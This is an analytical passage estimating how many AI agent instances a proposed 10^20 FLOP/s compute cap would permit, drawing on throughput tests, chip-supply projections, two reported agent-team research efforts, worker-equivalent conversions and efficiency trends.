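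SemiAnalysis' May test of DeepSeek's model on GB200s gave a much lower figure. At 36 tokens per second per user, the throughput it measured would support only 42,000 instances at the 4-bit cap. Artificial Analysis saw the software settings for running the model improve almost daily after its release, so even a result a few weeks old could be far too low.

Older chips would run far fewer agents under the same cap. An H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory, ran only 1.4 agents, so a cluster of H200s at the 8-bit cap would run about 71,000. The comparison probably favors the newer chip somewhat, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system and Artificial Analysis set up the H200s, but tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap.

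### Agents running the best models

Kimi and DeepSeek's models take little compute to run, but they are well behind the best commercial models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in May. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A cap that allows a million instances of a model like Kimi may allow far fewer of a model like Fable.

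The best available estimate for top models is from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), and it covers how many agents the world's future chips could run. Li and Bye start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because memory supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They convert those shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. They count each session that runs without a break as one agent, and have in mind the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

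Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running on frontier models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026) treats this figure as the upper bound in *The Epoch Brief*.

The DeepSeek figure makes it possible to scale the estimate down to the cap. If each chip ran 57.5 agents, as in AA-AgentPerf:

- Chips: 1.9 billion / 57.5 = about 33 million GB300-equivalents
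- The cap's share, 8-bit: 20,000 / 33 million = 0.06%
- Frontier agents at the cap, 8-bit: 0.06% of 33 to 171 million = 20,000 to 100,000

The chip total is plausible. If chip sales keep growing as they have, the chips sold in those three years will have as much 8-bit computing power as about 45 million GB300s. Using that number instead would lower the agent counts by about a quarter.

| Estimate | Model | Tokens per second per instance | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
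|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's throughput model, 25,000 tokens of input | Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 480,000 | 950,000 | 1.9 million |
| SemiAnalysis' May test, GB200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 42,000 | 83,000 | 170,000 |
| AA-AgentPerf, GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 380,000 | 1.15 million | 2.3 million |
| Li and Bye, scaled to the cap | Frontier models | not fixed | 7,000–35,000 | 20,000–100,000 | 40,000–210,000 |

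On these figures, a GB300 runs one to five frontier agents, so each agent needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one using DeepSeek's model. The frontier estimate relies partly on the hourly cost of an agent's work, which is less direct evidence than a count of agents on a test system. Still, tens of thousands of instances is a better guess than millions for the systems Aguirre is most concerned about.

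### Two known teams of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR (CNN, *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team was larger, with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

Neither company has published how much computation is involved, so the table uses two sets of assumptions. The low case uses the earlier figure of 10^13 FLOP/s per agent, which includes almost no computation for reading.

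The high case uses 600 billion operations per token, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. It also includes reading. For the median coding request that Quilici and colleagues recorded, with 95% of the input already stored, the model would read about 10.7 new tokens for every token it wrote:

- Tokens read and written: 50 × 11.7 = about 580 per second
- Per agent: 580 × 600 billion = 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s

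| | OpenAI's team | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 950 |
| Rate, low case | 10^17 FLOP/s (0.1% of the cap) | 10^16 FLOP/s (0.01%) |
| Rate, high case | 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s (3.5%) | 3.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s (0.3%) |
| Total, high case | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| GB300s needed, at one to five agents each | 1,900–10,000 | 180–950 |

If the cap counts operations performed, neither team would have come near it. The high estimate leaves out attention, which can use more arithmetic than the weights do when the context is long, but OpenAI's team would have needed 29 times that estimate to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. The team's total computation is also only about a thousandth of Aguirre's other limit, 10^27 FLOP, so the computation used to train the model would matter far more for that limit.

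The answer is less certain if the cap counts the chips' peak rate. At one agent per chip, OpenAI's team would have needed 10,000 GB300s. Their combined peak rate is 1.5 times the cap in 4-bit, half the cap in 8-bit and a quarter of it in 16-bit. A cap on peak 4-bit rates might have forced OpenAI to use a smaller team or a smaller model. Anthropic's team would have used at most 14% of the cap, even in 4-bit.

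In the high case, OpenAI's team exceeded Aguirre's lower threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s by a factor of 3.5. The threshold also applies to what a cluster is capable of, and 1,900 GB300s have a peak 16-bit rate of almost 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If those chips formed one cluster, OpenAI would have needed permission from a governor to keep it running, even though the team itself was probably legal.

### Converting the cap into human workers

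Several writers have tried to express computing power as a number of human workers. Epoch AI did this in October 2025 for OpenAI's service, which then ran at about 10^20 FLOP/s, so its result is also an estimate for the cap. The service processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens make up a day of human work in two ways.

- Thinking speed: at 380 words per minute for eight hours, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens. That gives 80 million workers.
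- Tasks: on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method divides the computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10^15 FLOP/s:

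10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 workers

Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

The methods give different results mainly because a language model does much less arithmetic than the brain estimate assumes a brain does. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day, spread over 19 trillion tokens, comes to about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A model writing at the speed a person thinks would therefore do about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a two-hundredth of the brain figure. The brain method also counts a worker's brain for all 24 hours, while the token method counts only eight hours of work. Together, these differences make the thinking-speed estimate almost 700 times as high as the brain estimate. The task estimate is lower than the thinking-speed estimate because GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working time.

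The brain method is the weaker of the two, because nobody knows precisely how fast the brain computes, and a model doesn't have to match that rate to do the same work. The token method uses tasks that models have completed, but it applies only to work that AI can already do. Epoch AI did not conclude that GPT-5 could replace 7 million employees.

For Aguirre's purpose, the more relevant comparison is with AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people in total, and not all of them do research. At the 8-bit cap, the scaled estimate from Li and Bye is 20,000 to 100,000 frontier agents. Working all 168 hours of the week, they could match the hours of 84,000 to 440,000 full-time employees. A single system that complies with the cap could therefore work many times as many hours as the entire frontier AI workforce.

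Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's page, that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might limit the progress of even millions of automated researchers. A cap on the number of instances would matter less if coordination was already the bottleneck.

### More instances under the same cap

Even if the cap stays at 10^20 FLOP/s, the number of instances it permits rises, partly because hardware improves. Li's growth rates, 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for computing power, imply that the number rose about 1.8-fold in the year to mid-2026.

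The next chips may bring a larger jump. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt for a Rubin rack as for a GB300 rack, at 160 tokens per second per user. In 8-bit operations, a Rubin cluster reaches the cap at about 14 megawatts, compared with 39 for GB300s:

30 × 14 / 39 = about 11 times as much throughput at the cap

In 16-bit, it would be about 24 times as much. This is a vendor's best case at high speed, and the gain would probably be smaller at 30 tokens per second, where GB300s do well.

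Smaller models and better software can reduce the computation needed for a given result, even on the same chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.4 of that yearly drop if the price of computing performance falls 30% a year, as Aguirre assumes. Some of the remaining factor of nine may come from lower profit margins rather than less computation.

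Other evidence suggests that prices are falling more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving annually. Zhu's index tracks prices across the market, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a particular score, so both can be right. Zhu's result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those flagged for contamination, where models may have seen the answers in training, changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points.

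The table shows the effect of each rate if it continued for two years and came entirely from using the cap's FLOP/s more efficiently. The last column gives the cap that would keep the number of instances at a fixed level of performance the same as it is now.

| Measure | Gain per year | Gain after two years | Cap needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work per unit of 8-bit FLOP/s (Li) | 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
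| Quality-adjusted token prices (Zhu) | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Operations for a fixed result in image recognition (Aguirre's source) | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Cost of fixed benchmark performance (Epoch AI) | 13 times | 170 times | 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

At the fastest rate, the limit would have to fall below Aguirre's reporting threshold within two years. Excluding gains from cheaper chips, it would fall to about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just above the threshold. That is the peak 8-bit rate of about 240 GB300s, which fill three or four racks.

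Developers may not use these gains to run more copies of the same model. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use per task grew faster than the price per token fell. Developers also build larger models, such as Kimi K3, which is almost three times the size of K2.6. The number of instances at the cap could then stay flat or fall while each instance became more capable.
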